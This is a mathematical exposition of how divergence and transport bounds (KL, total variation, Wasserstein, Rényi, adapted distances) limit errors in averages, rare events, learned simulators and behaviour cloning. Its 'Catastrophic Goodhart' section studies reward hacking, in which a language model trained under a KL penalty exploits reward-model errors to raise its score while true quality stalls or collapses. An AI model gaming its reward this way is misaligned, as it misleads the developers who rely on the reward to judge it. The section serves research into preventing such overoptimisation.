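Total variation suits functions with a limited range. If f takes values between a and b, its average equals a plus the integral, over all levels s from a to b, of the probability that f exceeds s. Each of these probabilities is off by at most the total variation, so with Pinsker's inequality

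$$|\mathbb{E}_P f-\mathbb{E}_Q f|\le (b-a)\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\le (b-a)\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}\,,$$

with KL in either direction. The slope of f plays no part. A contract that pays 10 million euros when the water passes 3 metres, and nothing otherwise, has a jump that no Lipschitz constant covers. A total variation of 0.001 still fixes its expected payout to within 10,000 euros.

Arsenyan and colleagues point out that the means of P and Q differ by at most W2, and so do their root second moments, the square roots of the average squared length. The same is true of the root second moment along any single direction. W1 also bounds the difference in means, but not the difference in second moments. Suppose the data are always 0 and the model outputs 0 except once in a million draws, when it outputs 10,000. The model's average square is then 100 instead of 0, but W1 is only 0.01, while W2 is 10.

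| Quantity the user needs | Largest possible error |
|---|---|
| Average of a function with slope at most L | L·W1 |
| Mean of the outputs | W1, which is at most W2 |
| Root second moment | W2 |
| Average of a function with values from a to b | (b − a)·TV, at most (b − a)·√(KL/2) |
| Probability of an event | TV, at most √(KL/2) |

### A small KL with a mean of 101 instead of 1

As the first section showed, a small forward KL does not guarantee an accurate mean. In an example from Arsenyan and colleagues, the error even grows without limit. Let the target P be the exponential distribution with mean 1. The model draws from P with probability 1 − δ, and otherwise draws uniformly from the interval between n and n + 2, where δ = 1/√n. The model's density is never less than 1 − δ times that of the target, so the log ratio in the forward KL is at most −log(1 − δ) everywhere. With n = 10,000, one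 output in a hundred is a wild one:

| Quantity | Value at n = 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.01 |
| Forward KL | 0.01 nats |
| Reverse KL | 100 nats |
| Mean | 101 for the model, 1 for the target |
| Root second moment | 1,000 for the model, 1.4 for the target |
| W1 | 100 |
| W2 | about 1,000 |

As n grows, total variation and forward KL fall to zero, while the model's mean grows like √n. Anyone who used this model to estimate an average cost would be wrong by a factor of a hundred, even though the KL is very small.

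Around 10,001, the model has density 0.005 and the target has density e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰¹, so the log ratio is about 9,996. One percent of the model's outputs fall there, so the reverse KL is about 100 nats. Forward KL averages over the data, which almost never fall in that interval. This is a limitation here because the KL theorems for diffusion samplers in the first section bound the forward direction.

If the user knows a sensible upper limit for the data, clipping values at that limit is a simple fix. Clipping at 20 hardly affects the target, which exceeds 20 about twice in a billion draws. By the data-processing inequality, clipping cannot increase the total variation. The clipped values range from 0 to 20, so the error in the mean is at most 20 × 0.01 = 0.2, and the model's mean drops to 1.19.

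### When KL does control an unbounded average

The Donsker–Varadhan inequality settles when KL is enough without clipping. For any two distributions A and B and any function g,

$$\mathbb{E}_A\, g\le \mathrm{KL}(A\|B)+\log\mathbb{E}_B\, e^{g}.$$

To see why, let B′ be the distribution obtained by multiplying the density of B by $e^g$ and rescaling. The right-hand side minus the left-hand side is KL(A‖B′), which is never negative.

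Gourgoulias, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2017), in *How biased is your model?*, use this to bound the error in an average. Setting $g=\lambda(f-\mathbb{E}_B f)$ and dividing by λ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_A f-\mathbb{E}_B f\le\inf_{\lambda>0}\frac{\mathrm{KL}(A\|B)+\log\mathbb{E}_B\,e^{\lambda(f-\mathbb{E}_B f)}}{\lambda}.$$

The bound is also provably tight. For every sufficiently small KL budget, reweighting B by an exponential of f gives a distribution A that attains the bound.

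The second term in the numerator depends on how often f takes extreme values under B. A function is called sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if this term is at most $\lambda^2\sigma^2/2$ for all λ, as it is for a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Minimising over λ then gives

$$|\mathbb{E}_A f-\mathbb{E}_B f|\le\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(A\|B)} .$$

*Semi-supervised Batch Learning From Logged Data* (2022) proves the same bound in a few lines, using a quadratic in λ that is never negative. For the two Gaussians of equal width in the first section, the bound equals m, the exact difference between their means.

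An exponential distribution has a somewhat heavier tail than a Gaussian. For such tails, *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) bounds the increase in the mean by $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}+c\,\mathrm{KL}$, where c describes the tail. For the exponential distribution with mean 1, σ and c are both 1. A reverse KL of 0.01 nats would keep the model's mean below 1.16 (the exact limit is 1.15), whereas a forward KL of 0.01 nats allowed a mean of 101.

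The light tail must belong to the second argument of the KL. Reverse KL, KL(Q‖P), controls averages when the data have light tails, which is a fact about the data that a user may know in advance. Forward KL controls them when the model's outputs have light tails, and this needs checking for each model. In the contaminated example, the standard deviation of the outputs is 995. The Gaussian formula then suggests a possible error of 995 × √0.02, or about 141, so the actual error of 100 should surprise nobody. If both distributions are sub-Gaussian, as Mroueh notes, the smaller of the two bounds applies. (The same argument, applied to all Lipschitz functions at once, leads to the transport inequalities of a later section.)

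### Catastrophic Goodhart

Developers use KL to control an unbounded average when they train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They first fit a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate a response, and then train the language model to maximize the average predicted reward minus a penalty β·KL(π‖π₀). Here π is the trained model's distribution over responses and π₀ is that of the base model it started from. The penalty keeps the responses close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

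Since π₀ is the second argument, what the penalty can do depends on the tail of the reward over the base model's responses. If the reward is sub-Gaussian over those responses, training can raise its average by at most σ√(2KL). Mroueh uses this bound to explain Gao and colleagues' earlier finding that predicted reward grows roughly like the square root of KL. The bound also covers Best-of-N sampling, whose KL is at most log N − (N − 1)/N. For N = 100, the KL is at most 3.6 nats, so the gain is at most 2.7σ. With Gaussian rewards, the true gain is 2.5σ.

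*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) replaces the upper bound with an equality that contains both directions of KL. The best policy under the penalty has probabilities proportional to $\pi_0 e^{r/\beta}$, where r is the reward, so the log ratio of π to π₀ is r/β minus a constant. Averaging this under each distribution and subtracting gives a gain of

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi r-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}r=\beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi)\big].$$

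All of this concerns the predicted reward, which is only an estimate of what people want. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the predicted reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility of a response and X is the reward model's error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than $e^{-\lambda t}$ for every positive λ. If U is heavy-tailed, the average of $e^{\lambda U}$ is infinite for every positive λ, so the Donsker–Varadhan bound is infinite and gives no guarantee.

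Their first theorem shows that a small KL does not limit the average reward when the reward is heavy-tailed under the base model. For any M and any ε > 0, there is a distribution with average reward above M and a KL of less than ε from the base model. The proof raises the probability of rewards above a high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c. This adds at least about c to the average, while the KL is at most about (c/t) times the log of one over the original probability. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL approaches zero as the threshold rises. A further theorem extends the result to language models, whose reward depends only on the finished text.

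For example, if the reward of a base-model response exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for every t above 1, the average reward is 1.5. Responses with rewards above 10,000 earn 15,000 on average, so raising their probability from one in a trillion to one in a thousand raises the average reward by 15, with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats from the base model. Raising the probability of a reward above a million to one in 100,000 gives the same gain with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. If the tail were exponential instead, with probability $e^{-t}$ of exceeding t, raising the probability of a reward above 10,000 to one in a thousand would raise the average by only 10 and require a divergence of about 10 nats. A higher threshold would not reduce the divergence needed for the same gain.

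The trained model in this example behaves like the base model in 99.9% of its responses. If the true utility has a light tail, the small KL guarantees that average utility hardly changes, so almost all of the large gain in reward is error. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

The light-tailed case is much more favourable, provided the error is independent of the utility. The best policy reweights responses by $e^{U/\beta}=e^{V/\beta}e^{X/\beta}$. If these weights have a finite average, independence ensures that the second factor does not affect the distribution of V, so training improves V exactly as if there were no error. For example, if V and X are independent Gaussians with standard deviations of 1 and 2, a KL of 10 nats raises the average reward by 10 points, of which 8 are error and 2 are real improvement. Kwa and colleagues prove that, if V has no upper limit,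 its average grows without bound as the penalty weakens.

Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say it seems to fail in practice. In their example, V is a standard Gaussian, and the error averages zero at every value of V but is nonzero only when V lies between −1 and 1. Extremely high rewards then come almost entirely from large errors on mediocre responses, so expected utility cannot rise above 1, however high the required reward.

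### How heavy are the tails of real reward models?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a Pythia-based model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The Pythia model's rewards looked roughly Gaussian, as did Starling's rewards for the Llama text. Starling's rewards for random tokens were ambiguous, but the Llama text is the more relevant test because a real base model writes text, not random tokens.

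Sampling seldom reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one scored only a few points above average and had a log probability of about −1,340 under the Llama model. A policy that used it in 1% of its responses would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the Llama model and would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. These measurements suggest that the two models do not have the heavy tails that the theorem requires, although the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences. The measurements also concern the tail of the whole reward, not of the error alone.

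Gao and colleagues had nonetheless found that too much training on a smaller reward model lowers true quality, as judged by a larger one. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is dependence between error and utility. If they are right, a developer who finds that a reward is light-tailed has ruled out the failure caused by heavy tails, but not the more ordinary failure caused by this dependence.

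The theorem also leaves open whether training would ever find the harmful policies. In the comments on the post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, one reader objected that training could only learn such a policy by trying some of the extreme responses, whose rewards would be so large that developers could easily catch them as outliers. The post's author accepted the criticism and changed the post to say that detection could be "difficult" rather than "impossible". The remaining concern was future training methods whose rewards humans cannot inspect so easily.

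El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also found that the tail of the gap between goal and measure decides whether optimising the measure is useful, useless or harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that this gap is independent of the goal, and model optimisation as keeping only items whose measure exceeds a rising threshold. If goal and gap are jointly Gaussian and the goal varies more, the goal keeps rising in proportion to the threshold, even though its correlation with the measure among the remaining items fades to zero. In their heavy-tailed example, large gaps tend to come with low values of the goal, and optimisation drives the goal to its minimum. A lighter tail makes this decline faster, so how the gap and the goal depend on each other can matter as much as the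 tail.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment with actual language models in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the scores of a small reward model and judged the results with a stronger one. To create heavy tails, they raised the size of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept its sign, which leaves the ranking of responses unchanged. When they trained on the altered scores with a KL penalty, the training reward kept rising, but the scores from the stronger model first improved and then collapsed. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment, where the heavy tail arose because the language model exploited flaws in an unaltered reward model.

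Zhang and colleagues compare KL with Rényi divergences, which punish large density ratios more severely. For an order α above 1,

$$D_\alpha(A\|B)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\mathbb{E}_B\Big[\Big(\frac{a}{b}\Big)^{\alpha}\Big],$$

where a and b are the densities, and the limit as α approaches 1 is KL. At order 2, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the error in an average by the standard deviation of f under B times $\sqrt{e^{D_2}-1}$. This requires a finite variance but no light tail. In the earlier example with tail 1/t³, the change that cost 0.02 nats of KL has a Rényi divergence of 13.8 nats at order 2, so a penalty on it would have discouraged the change.

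In the experiments, the stronger model's scores levelled off under Rényi penalties instead of collapsing. Some of this stability may come from a stronger penalty, because all runs in the first experiment used the same β and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL. Zhang and colleagues also emphasise that the first experiment is a stress test, since open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. Their theorem bounds the gain in reward for many heavy-tailed distributions, but the bound does not shrink to zero with the divergence, so it does not guarantee that an average is accurate.

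Bounding the reward is simpler, and by the range rule KL then limits how much its average can change, for any policy. But when extreme outcomes really occur, clipping their rewards introduces a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading program rewarded for profit, whose reward would no longer reflect the full size of huge gains and losses.

### Events close to a threshold

A small Wasserstein distance keeps errors in average cost small when costs change gradually, as most do, but it doesn't guarantee accurate probabilities of crossing a threshold. Suppose a river always peaks at 2.999 metres and the model always predicts 3.001 metres. W1 and W2 are both 2 millimetres, but the probability of a peak above 3 metres is 0 for the river and 1 for the model. Any Wasserstein bound above zero, however small, allows an error this large.

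A bound returns if the user allows a margin. For an event E, let $E^r$ contain all points within distance r of E. Then

$$Q(E)\le P(E^r)+\frac{W_1(P,Q)}{r}.$$

The proof pairs model outputs with data points using the coupling that has the smallest average distance, which is W1. If a model output lies in E, either the data point paired with it lies in $E^r$ or the two are more than r apart. By Markov's inequality, the second case has probability at most W1/r. With W2, W2²/r² can replace W1/r, and exchanging P and Q gives a bound in the other direction.

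If W1 is 2 millimetres and the margin is 10 centimetres, the extra term is 0.02, so the model's probability of a level above 3 metres is at most two percentage points higher than the real probability of a level above 2.9 metres. If W2 is 2 millimetres, the extra term falls to 0.0004. An engineer who can state a safety requirement with such a margin loses little by having only a Wasserstein guarantee.

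A margin also gives an ordinary error bound if the data do not cluster at the threshold. Suppose the density of water levels near 3 metres is at most M per metre. A margin of r then changes the real probability by at most M·r, and choosing the best r limits the error to 2√(M·W1). With M = 0.5 and W1 = 0.002 metres, the limit is 0.063. Halving it requires a W1 four times smaller.

Sometimes the user can replace the probability that the water exceeds 3 metres with the average amount by which it does, counted as zero when it stays below. This amount is a function of the water level with slope at most 1, so its average is accurate to within W1, with no margin and no condition on the density. If damage depends on the depth of flooding, this average is often more useful than the probability.

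### Rare events

A small KL divergence or total variation distance limits the absolute error in the probability of every event, including the event that a quantity exceeds a given threshold. The relative error can still be large for rare events. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL of 0.01 nats allows an error of up to about 7 percentage points, which is too loose to be useful for an event that happens once in a thousand cases.

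An exact calculation is only slightly more reassuring. Let the event have probability p under the data and q under the model. By the data-processing inequality, recording only whether the event occurred cannot increase the KL, so

$$p\log\frac pq+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}\le\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q).$$

With p = 0.001 and a forward KL of 0.01, the smallest possible q satisfies log(p/q) = 11. The model may give the event a probability of 1.7 in 100 million, about 60,000 times too low. A model that changes only the overall weight of the event, and is otherwise perfect, reaches this limit. Reverse KL is no safer in this respect, because it allows the event to disappear completely:

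| Guarantee | Lowest q when p = 0.1% | Highest q when p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL of 0.01 nats | 0.0000017% | 1.35% |
| Reverse KL of 0.01 nats | 0 | 0.82% |
| Total variation of 0.01 | 0 | 1.1% |

For a useful estimate, the KL must be small compared with the event's probability, p. To guarantee that the model gives the event at least half its true probability, the forward KL must be below about 0.19p. For a one-in-a-thousand event, that is 0.00019 nats for the complete output, not per pixel or per token.

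Wasserstein guarantees have the same problem. With a margin r of 10 centimetres, W1 must be below a tenth of a millimetre just to make the extra term W1/r as small as the one-in-a-thousand probability that the user wants to know.

Rényi divergences do better here, too. *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues, 2018) uses them to bound how much a rare event's probability changes when a model's parameters change. In the same two-outcome calculation, if $D_2(P\|Q)$ is 0.01 nats, the model must give the one-in-a-thousand event a probability of at least about 1 in 12,000, whereas the same value of forward KL allows 1 in 60 million. Only a bound on the largest density ratio keeps the relative error equally small for all events. If p(x)/q(x) never exceeds 1.1, the model gives every event, however rare, at least 91% of its true probability.

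## When generated outputs drive a sequence of decisions

An insurer fixes its damage formula before seeing the simulated floods, but many users of generated data act, look at the result and act again. For example, a trader tests a strategy on simulated prices, and a robot carries out an action that a model generated, then chooses the next one from wherever it ended up. In these uses, it also matters what one can infer about later values from early ones, and whether early errors grow.

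### A signal of one thousandth

Suppose two processes, A and B, each produce a signal and then a payoff of +1 or −1 with equal probability. In A, the signal is 0.001 before a payoff of +1 and −0.001 before a payoff of −1. In B, the signal is always 0. Pairing outcomes with equal payoffs shows that W1 between the processes is only 0.001.

Suppose someone has the right to accept or refuse the payoff after seeing the signal. In A, they accept after a positive signal and earn 0.5 on average. In B, the signal reveals nothing, so the right is worth 0. If A is a simulator and B is reality, a buyer who pays 0.3 for the right expects to gain 0.2 but loses 0.3 on average. *Dynamic data generation and dynamic portfolio selection* (2025) contains a similar example, in which illusory early signals shrink towards zero but the loss they cause does not.

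This does not contradict the duality theorem, which covers functions with a limited slope. To earn 0.5 in A, a decision rule must go from never accepting to always accepting while the signal rises by 0.002. That is a slope of 500, and 500 × 0.001 equals the difference of 0.5. Optimising a strategy on a simulator may produce a rule this steep.

Total variation detects the problem in this example. It equals 1, its maximum, because the signal alone identifies the process. For any decision rule, the payoff depends only on the generated sequence and any random choices the rule makes. If payoffs are bounded, a small total variation between complete sequences therefore limits the value error of every rule at once, including the rule that looks best on the simulator.

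But total variation also gives false alarms. Let C be a copy of A with signals of ±0.002. The total variation between A and C is again 1, although the right to refuse is worth 0.5 in both.

### Wasserstein distance without foresight

The cheap coupling of A and B relies on foresight. It pairs B's signal of 0 with 0.001 or −0.001 depending on a payoff that B has not yet produced. Backhoff-Veraguas, Bartl and colleagues (2019), in *Adapted Wasserstein Distances and Stability in Mathematical Finance*, rule out such couplings. They call a coupling of two sequences X and Y causal if, at every time t,

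$$\Pr(Y_1,\dots,Y_t\in E\mid X_1,\dots,X_T)=\Pr(Y_1,\dots,Y_t\in E\mid X_1,\dots,X_t)$$

for every event E, so that the early part of Y does not depend on the future of X. A bi-causal coupling satisfies the same condition with X and Y exchanged. Minimising only over bi-causal couplings gives an adapted Wasserstein distance,

$$\mathcal{AW}_1(P,Q)=\inf_{\text{bi-causal}}\ \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}|X_t-Y_t| .$$

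This version, also called the nested distance, comes from earlier work by Pflug and Pichler. Backhoff-Veraguas and colleagues use a slightly different cost that also works in continuous time. The two distances are equivalent for finite sequences.

In the example, A's signal must now be independent of B's payoff. Half of all pairs then have opposite payoffs, which differ by 2, so the adapted distance between A and B is 1.001. Between A and C it is only 0.001, because pairing signals of the same sign doesn't require knowing the payoffs in advance.

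The adapted distance controls decisions because a bi-causal coupling lets us turn a rule that does well in A into a rule for B. At each step, we look at what B has produced so far, draw a matching history of A from the coupling, and do what the original rule would do there. This uses no information from the future. On average, the payoffs we accept in B differ from their partners in A by at most the adapted distance, so the best achievable values differ by no more than that.

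Backhoff-Veraguas and colleagues prove such results for financial hedging. Suppose a trading strategy with some starting capital always covers a contract's payoff under the model Q. If the strategy never holds more than k units of the asset and the payoff has slope at most L, then some strategy with the same starting capital has an average shortfall of at most $6(k+L)\,\mathcal{AW}_1(P,Q)$ under the real distribution P. With k = L = 1 and an adapted distance of 0.01, the bound is 0.12.

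But a trader does not know P and may keep the old strategy. The bound then has an extra term that grows with how steeply the strategy reacts to prices. Another theorem bounds the change in the best achievable expected utility.

*Dynamic data generation and dynamic portfolio selection* proves an adapted W2 guarantee for a diffusion model that generates sequences, without requiring the data to have a density or a bounded range. *Nested Optimal Transport Distances* (2025) recommends the adapted distance for judging simulated financial series meant for hedging, deciding when to stop or reinforcement learning. An ordinary W2 theorem that treats each whole sequence as a point in a high-dimensional space does not support these uses.

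### Ten steps in a learned simulator

A learned simulator, or world model, generates the next state of an environment from the current state and an action. A program can feed each output back in to generate a whole trajectory and use it to test a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. A policy's value is its expected total reward, and we want to know how far its value in the simulator is from its value in the real environment.

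Suppose the simulated next state is always within total variation ε of the real one. We can then couple a real and a simulated run so that, as long as they agree, they separate at each step with probability at most ε. The probability that they separate within H steps is therefore at most Hε. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) obtains the corresponding bound min{1, Hε} on the total variation. If only the final state earns a reward, between 0 and 1, the same bound applies to the value error. If every step earns such a reward, the errors add up to at most εH(H+1)/2. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this quadratic growth with the horizon as a major issue for learned simulators.

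Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, assume instead that the W1 error of a single step is at most Δ for every state and action. Let K be a Lipschitz constant for one step of the environment or the simulator, whichever is smaller. An existing error can then grow by at most a factor of K at each step before a new error of Δ joins it, which gives

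$$W_1\text{ after }n\text{ steps}\ \le\ \Delta\,(1+K+K^2+\dots+K^{n-1}).$$

K is below 1 when disturbances fade, as with a ball settling in a bowl, and above 1 when nearby states drift apart, as with a pole balanced on its end. The table below uses a one-step error of 0.01. Its last column assumes a reward at each of ten steps. The reward ranges from 0 to 1 for total variation and has a slope of 1 for W1.

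| One-step guarantee | Error after 10 steps | Error in total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| W1, K = 0.8 | 0.045 | 0.32 |
| W1, K = 1 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| W1, K = 1.2 | 0.26 | 1.06 |
| W1, K = 2 | 10.2 | 20.4 |

The error can grow as fast as the bound allows. If the environment multiplies the state by K and the simulator does the same but adds 0.01, the error after n steps equals the bound. The problem is worse over an infinite horizon. If each step discounts later rewards by a factor γ, the corresponding bound for rewards of slope 1 is γΔ/((1−γ)(1−γK)), provided γK is below 1. With γ = 0.9 and Δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.9 at K = 1 and 9 at K = 1.1, and there is no bound at K = 1.2.

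The total-variation bound doesn't involve K, but its assumption often can't be met. In an example from Asadi and colleagues, the environment randomly adds or subtracts a number, and the simulator does the same with a slightly different number. From any given state, total variation is then 1 after a single step, so the bound is useless however small the difference. The bound suits simulators of board games or text, where the simulator can get the next state exactly right. For positions and velocities, only the Wasserstein bound may be useful.

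The theorem with powers of K also assumes a fixed sequence of actions. When a policy reacts to the state, K has to describe the environment and the policy together, and *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) includes the policy's Lipschitz constants in its bound. Suppose K is 1 for fixed actions, an action shifts the next state by its own size, and the policy changes its action by half of any change in the state. K rises to 1.5 and the ten-step sum from 10 to 113 if the policy pushes the state away from its target, but K drops to 0.5 and the sum to 2 if the policy steers the state towards it.

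A value bound can avoid powers of K by using the simulator's continuation value, the expected reward from a given state onwards. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) shows that the value error is at most

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\mathbb{E}\big[\,|r-\hat r|+L_{t+1}\,W_1(\text{real next state},\ \text{simulated next state})\big],$$

where r and r̂ are the real and simulated rewards and $L_{t+1}$ is the Lipschitz constant of the continuation value. The average runs over states that the policy visits in the real environment, so the simulator may be poor elsewhere. The Lipschitz condition is indispensable, as the two-step example illustrates. With A as the simulator, the continuation value is 1 after a signal of 0.001 and 0 after −0.001, and the slope of 500 turns a tiny W1 into an error of 0.5.

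When a program searches for the best policy, the bound must hold for every policy it considers. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proves such a bound in Wasserstein distance by assuming one Lipschitz constant for the whole class. If every candidate's simulated value is within η of its true value, the candidate with the highest simulated value has a true value at most 2η below the best. For a reward between 0 and 1 at the end of ten steps and a total variation distance of 0.01 per step, η is 0.1 and the loss is at most 0.2. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* also analyses models that predict each candidate's reward directly. The bound for these models includes prediction error but no simulation error, so it has no factor of H.

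### Policies that imitate an expert

A generative model can also produce the actions. In behaviour cloning, a developer records an expert, often a person steering a robot, and trains a model to generate the expert's action from the current observation. As with generated text, the model trains on the expert's sequences but in use continues from its own. Three analyses of this feedback start from different measures of error:

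| Analysis | Measure of training error | Guarantee in use | Growth with the number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* | log loss on actions | complete trajectories close in a relative of total variation | none, if the range of the total reward and the policy class stay fixed |
| Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning* | W1 between action distributions | states and actions close at each time, with high probability | at most linear, with stabilising controllers and a policy that changes gradually |
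| Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* | root mean squared action error | no useful worst-case bound for smooth, simple policies | exponential in the worst case |

#### Log loss on discrete actions

Foster and colleagues use the fact that the environment responds to learner and expert by the same rules. Its transition probabilities therefore cancel from the likelihood ratio, and minimising log loss on actions amounts to maximum likelihood for complete trajectories. Suppose the expert's policy belongs to a finite class Π of candidates. With probability at least 1 − δ, n demonstrations give

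$$D_H^2=\int\big(\sqrt p-\sqrt q\,\big)^2\,dx\ \le\ \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where p and q are the trajectory distributions of expert and learner. This quantity, the squared Hellinger distance, never exceeds the forward KL, and its square root is at least the total variation.

If the expert is deterministic and the total reward lies between 0 and R, the learner's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most $8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)/n$. For a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, this bound is 1.4% of R, regardless of how many steps the task takes.

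Earlier analyses counted mistakes per step and found that the loss could grow like H² when every step earns a reward. Foster and colleagues instead consider the probability that the learner makes any mistake during a trajectory. Until the first mistake, learner and expert are in the same states, so this probability is the same on the expert's trajectories as on the learner's. A mistake may ruin the rest of the run, but the lost reward can't exceed R.

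The horizon can still affect the error in other ways. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, then R equals H. If the learner fits a separate policy for every step, log|Π| grows in proportion to H. If the expert acts randomly, the error generally shrinks like 1/√n instead of 1/n. In experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with rewards normalised, the learner's shortfall did not grow with the horizon.

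#### Continuous actions

This argument requires the learner to match the expert exactly most of the time, which is possible for text or chess moves but generally not for a steering angle. Simchowitz and colleagues show this with a simple learning problem. From n noiseless examples of a function with slope at most 1, a learner can achieve an error of order 1/n, yet the probability of predicting a new value exactly is zero. Total variation between the learned and the true action is therefore 1, however small the error. The learner can still make the root mean squared distance between the two actions small, and for a deterministic expert this distance equals W2 between their distributions.

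That distance can be a poor guide to performance, even when disturbances die out exponentially both in the environment alone and when the expert controls it. For smooth deterministic policies, with or without added noise from a fixed distribution, Simchowitz and colleagues construct problems in which the loss in performance over $H$ steps is at least a constant times $1.05^H$ times the achievable training error, up to a ceiling. The factor $1.05^H$ is about 1.6 for ten steps and about 130 for a hundred.

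The construction uses two environments that look identical in the demonstrations. For one choice of its parameter, each step multiplies a displacement of the first coordinate by 1.5 in the first environment and by −0.875 in the second. The first environment is stable if left alone because a second coordinate pulls the first coordinate back, but the demonstrated actions cancel this pull. The expert compensates by correcting every displacement of the first coordinate, by −1.5 times its size in the first environment and by +0.875 times in the second. The learner never sees this correction because no such displacement occurs in the relevant demonstrations.

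If the learner adds *a* times the displacement, a small initial error is multiplied at each step by |1.5 + *a*| in one environment and |*a* − 0.875| in the other. The larger of these factors is smallest at *a* = −0.3125, where both equal 1.1875. At that rate, the error grows by a factor of 5.6 in ten steps and more than 5,000 in fifty.

These are worst cases, and Simchowitz and colleagues identify several ways to avoid them. If the learned policy stabilises the environment, the drop in performance is at most a fixed multiple of the summed action errors, for example 30 times if disturbances shrink by 10% per step and the policy has slope 1. Expert data that spread widely enough around the usual path also prevent exponential growth. More complex policies can do so too, such as diffusion models or action chunking, in which the model generates several actions at once and carries them out without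 taking new observations in between. On the hard example, plain cloning's performance in use got worse while its validation loss was still falling. A diffusion policy did better, and chunks of four or eight actions helped further. However, if the environment is unstable without control, no choice of policy helps in the worst case.

#### Stabilising controllers and added noise

Block and colleagues prevent the growth by having the model generate short sequences of feedback controllers instead of bare actions. Each controller steers the robot back towards a reference path, so small deviations die out within a chunk. Let H be the number of chunks. At any given time, expert and imitator can then be paired so that the probability of their states or actions differing by more than ε is at most

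$$H\,\kappa(\varepsilon)+\frac{c}{\varepsilon}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}\big[W_1(\text{expert's controllers},\ \text{imitator's controllers})\big],$$

where c depends on the stability of the controllers. The function κ(ε) limits the total variation between the imitator's choices at two observations that lie ε apart. The continuity condition is needed because an imitator slightly off the expert's path might otherwise switch to a completely different manoeuvre.

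Suppose this total variation rises by 0.01 per millimetre, c is 1, and W1 is 0.0001 millimetres in each of ten chunks. With ε = 0.1 millimetres, both terms are 0.01, so the probability of a larger deviation is at most 2% at any given time. The required W1 is a thousandth of the tolerance because the proof converts an average distance into a probability.

Adding noise can provide the continuity. If the robot adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to its observation before passing it to the model, the distributions of choices for two observations a distance u apart differ by at most u/(2σ) in total variation. This follows from Pinsker's inequality and the KL formula for two Gaussians. Block and colleagues train the model on noisy observations and add the same noise in use. In a simulated quadrotor task, one demonstration with feedback controllers and large noise gave better results than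 ten demonstrations with neither, though results varied widely between training runs.

The guarantee covers each moment separately. A robot that passes an obstacle on the left in half of its runs, and later exits on the left in half of its runs, may match the expert at both moments but combine the two choices differently than the expert does. Matching whole trajectories requires a further condition, such as that the expert's choices depend only on the recent past.

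Block and colleagues note that if the total-variation error were small, neither the continuity condition nor the noise would be needed. They do not assume a small total-variation error because expert actions typically lie on low-dimensional surfaces, where the theorems that would guarantee it for diffusion models do not hold.

#### Results from 2026

Many robot models round continuous actions to a finite set of tokens, which makes log loss usable again. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) shows that the statistical error then shrinks at the best possible rate, but more data cannot remove the error from rounding the actions. This rounding error grows only polynomially with the horizon if the environment is stable and the rounded policy satisfies a continuity condition like that of Block and colleagues. Continuity in Wasserstein distance is not enough.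 Rounding each coordinate to evenly spaced bins tends to preserve the needed continuity, but a learned set of tokens can violate it even when the average rounding error is small.

Why action chunking works is also less clear than it seemed. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proved that sufficiently long chunks keep a learned policy stable if the environment is stable without feedback. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) compared chunking with policies that choose one action at each step, based on an observation from several steps earlier. On 90 simulated manipulation tasks, these delayed policies did at least as well as chunking. Delay also reduces compounding error, so making fewer decisions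 cannot be the whole explanation. In other settings, chunking kept an advantage, which Lazzati and colleagues attribute to an effect like averaging over several models with different delays.

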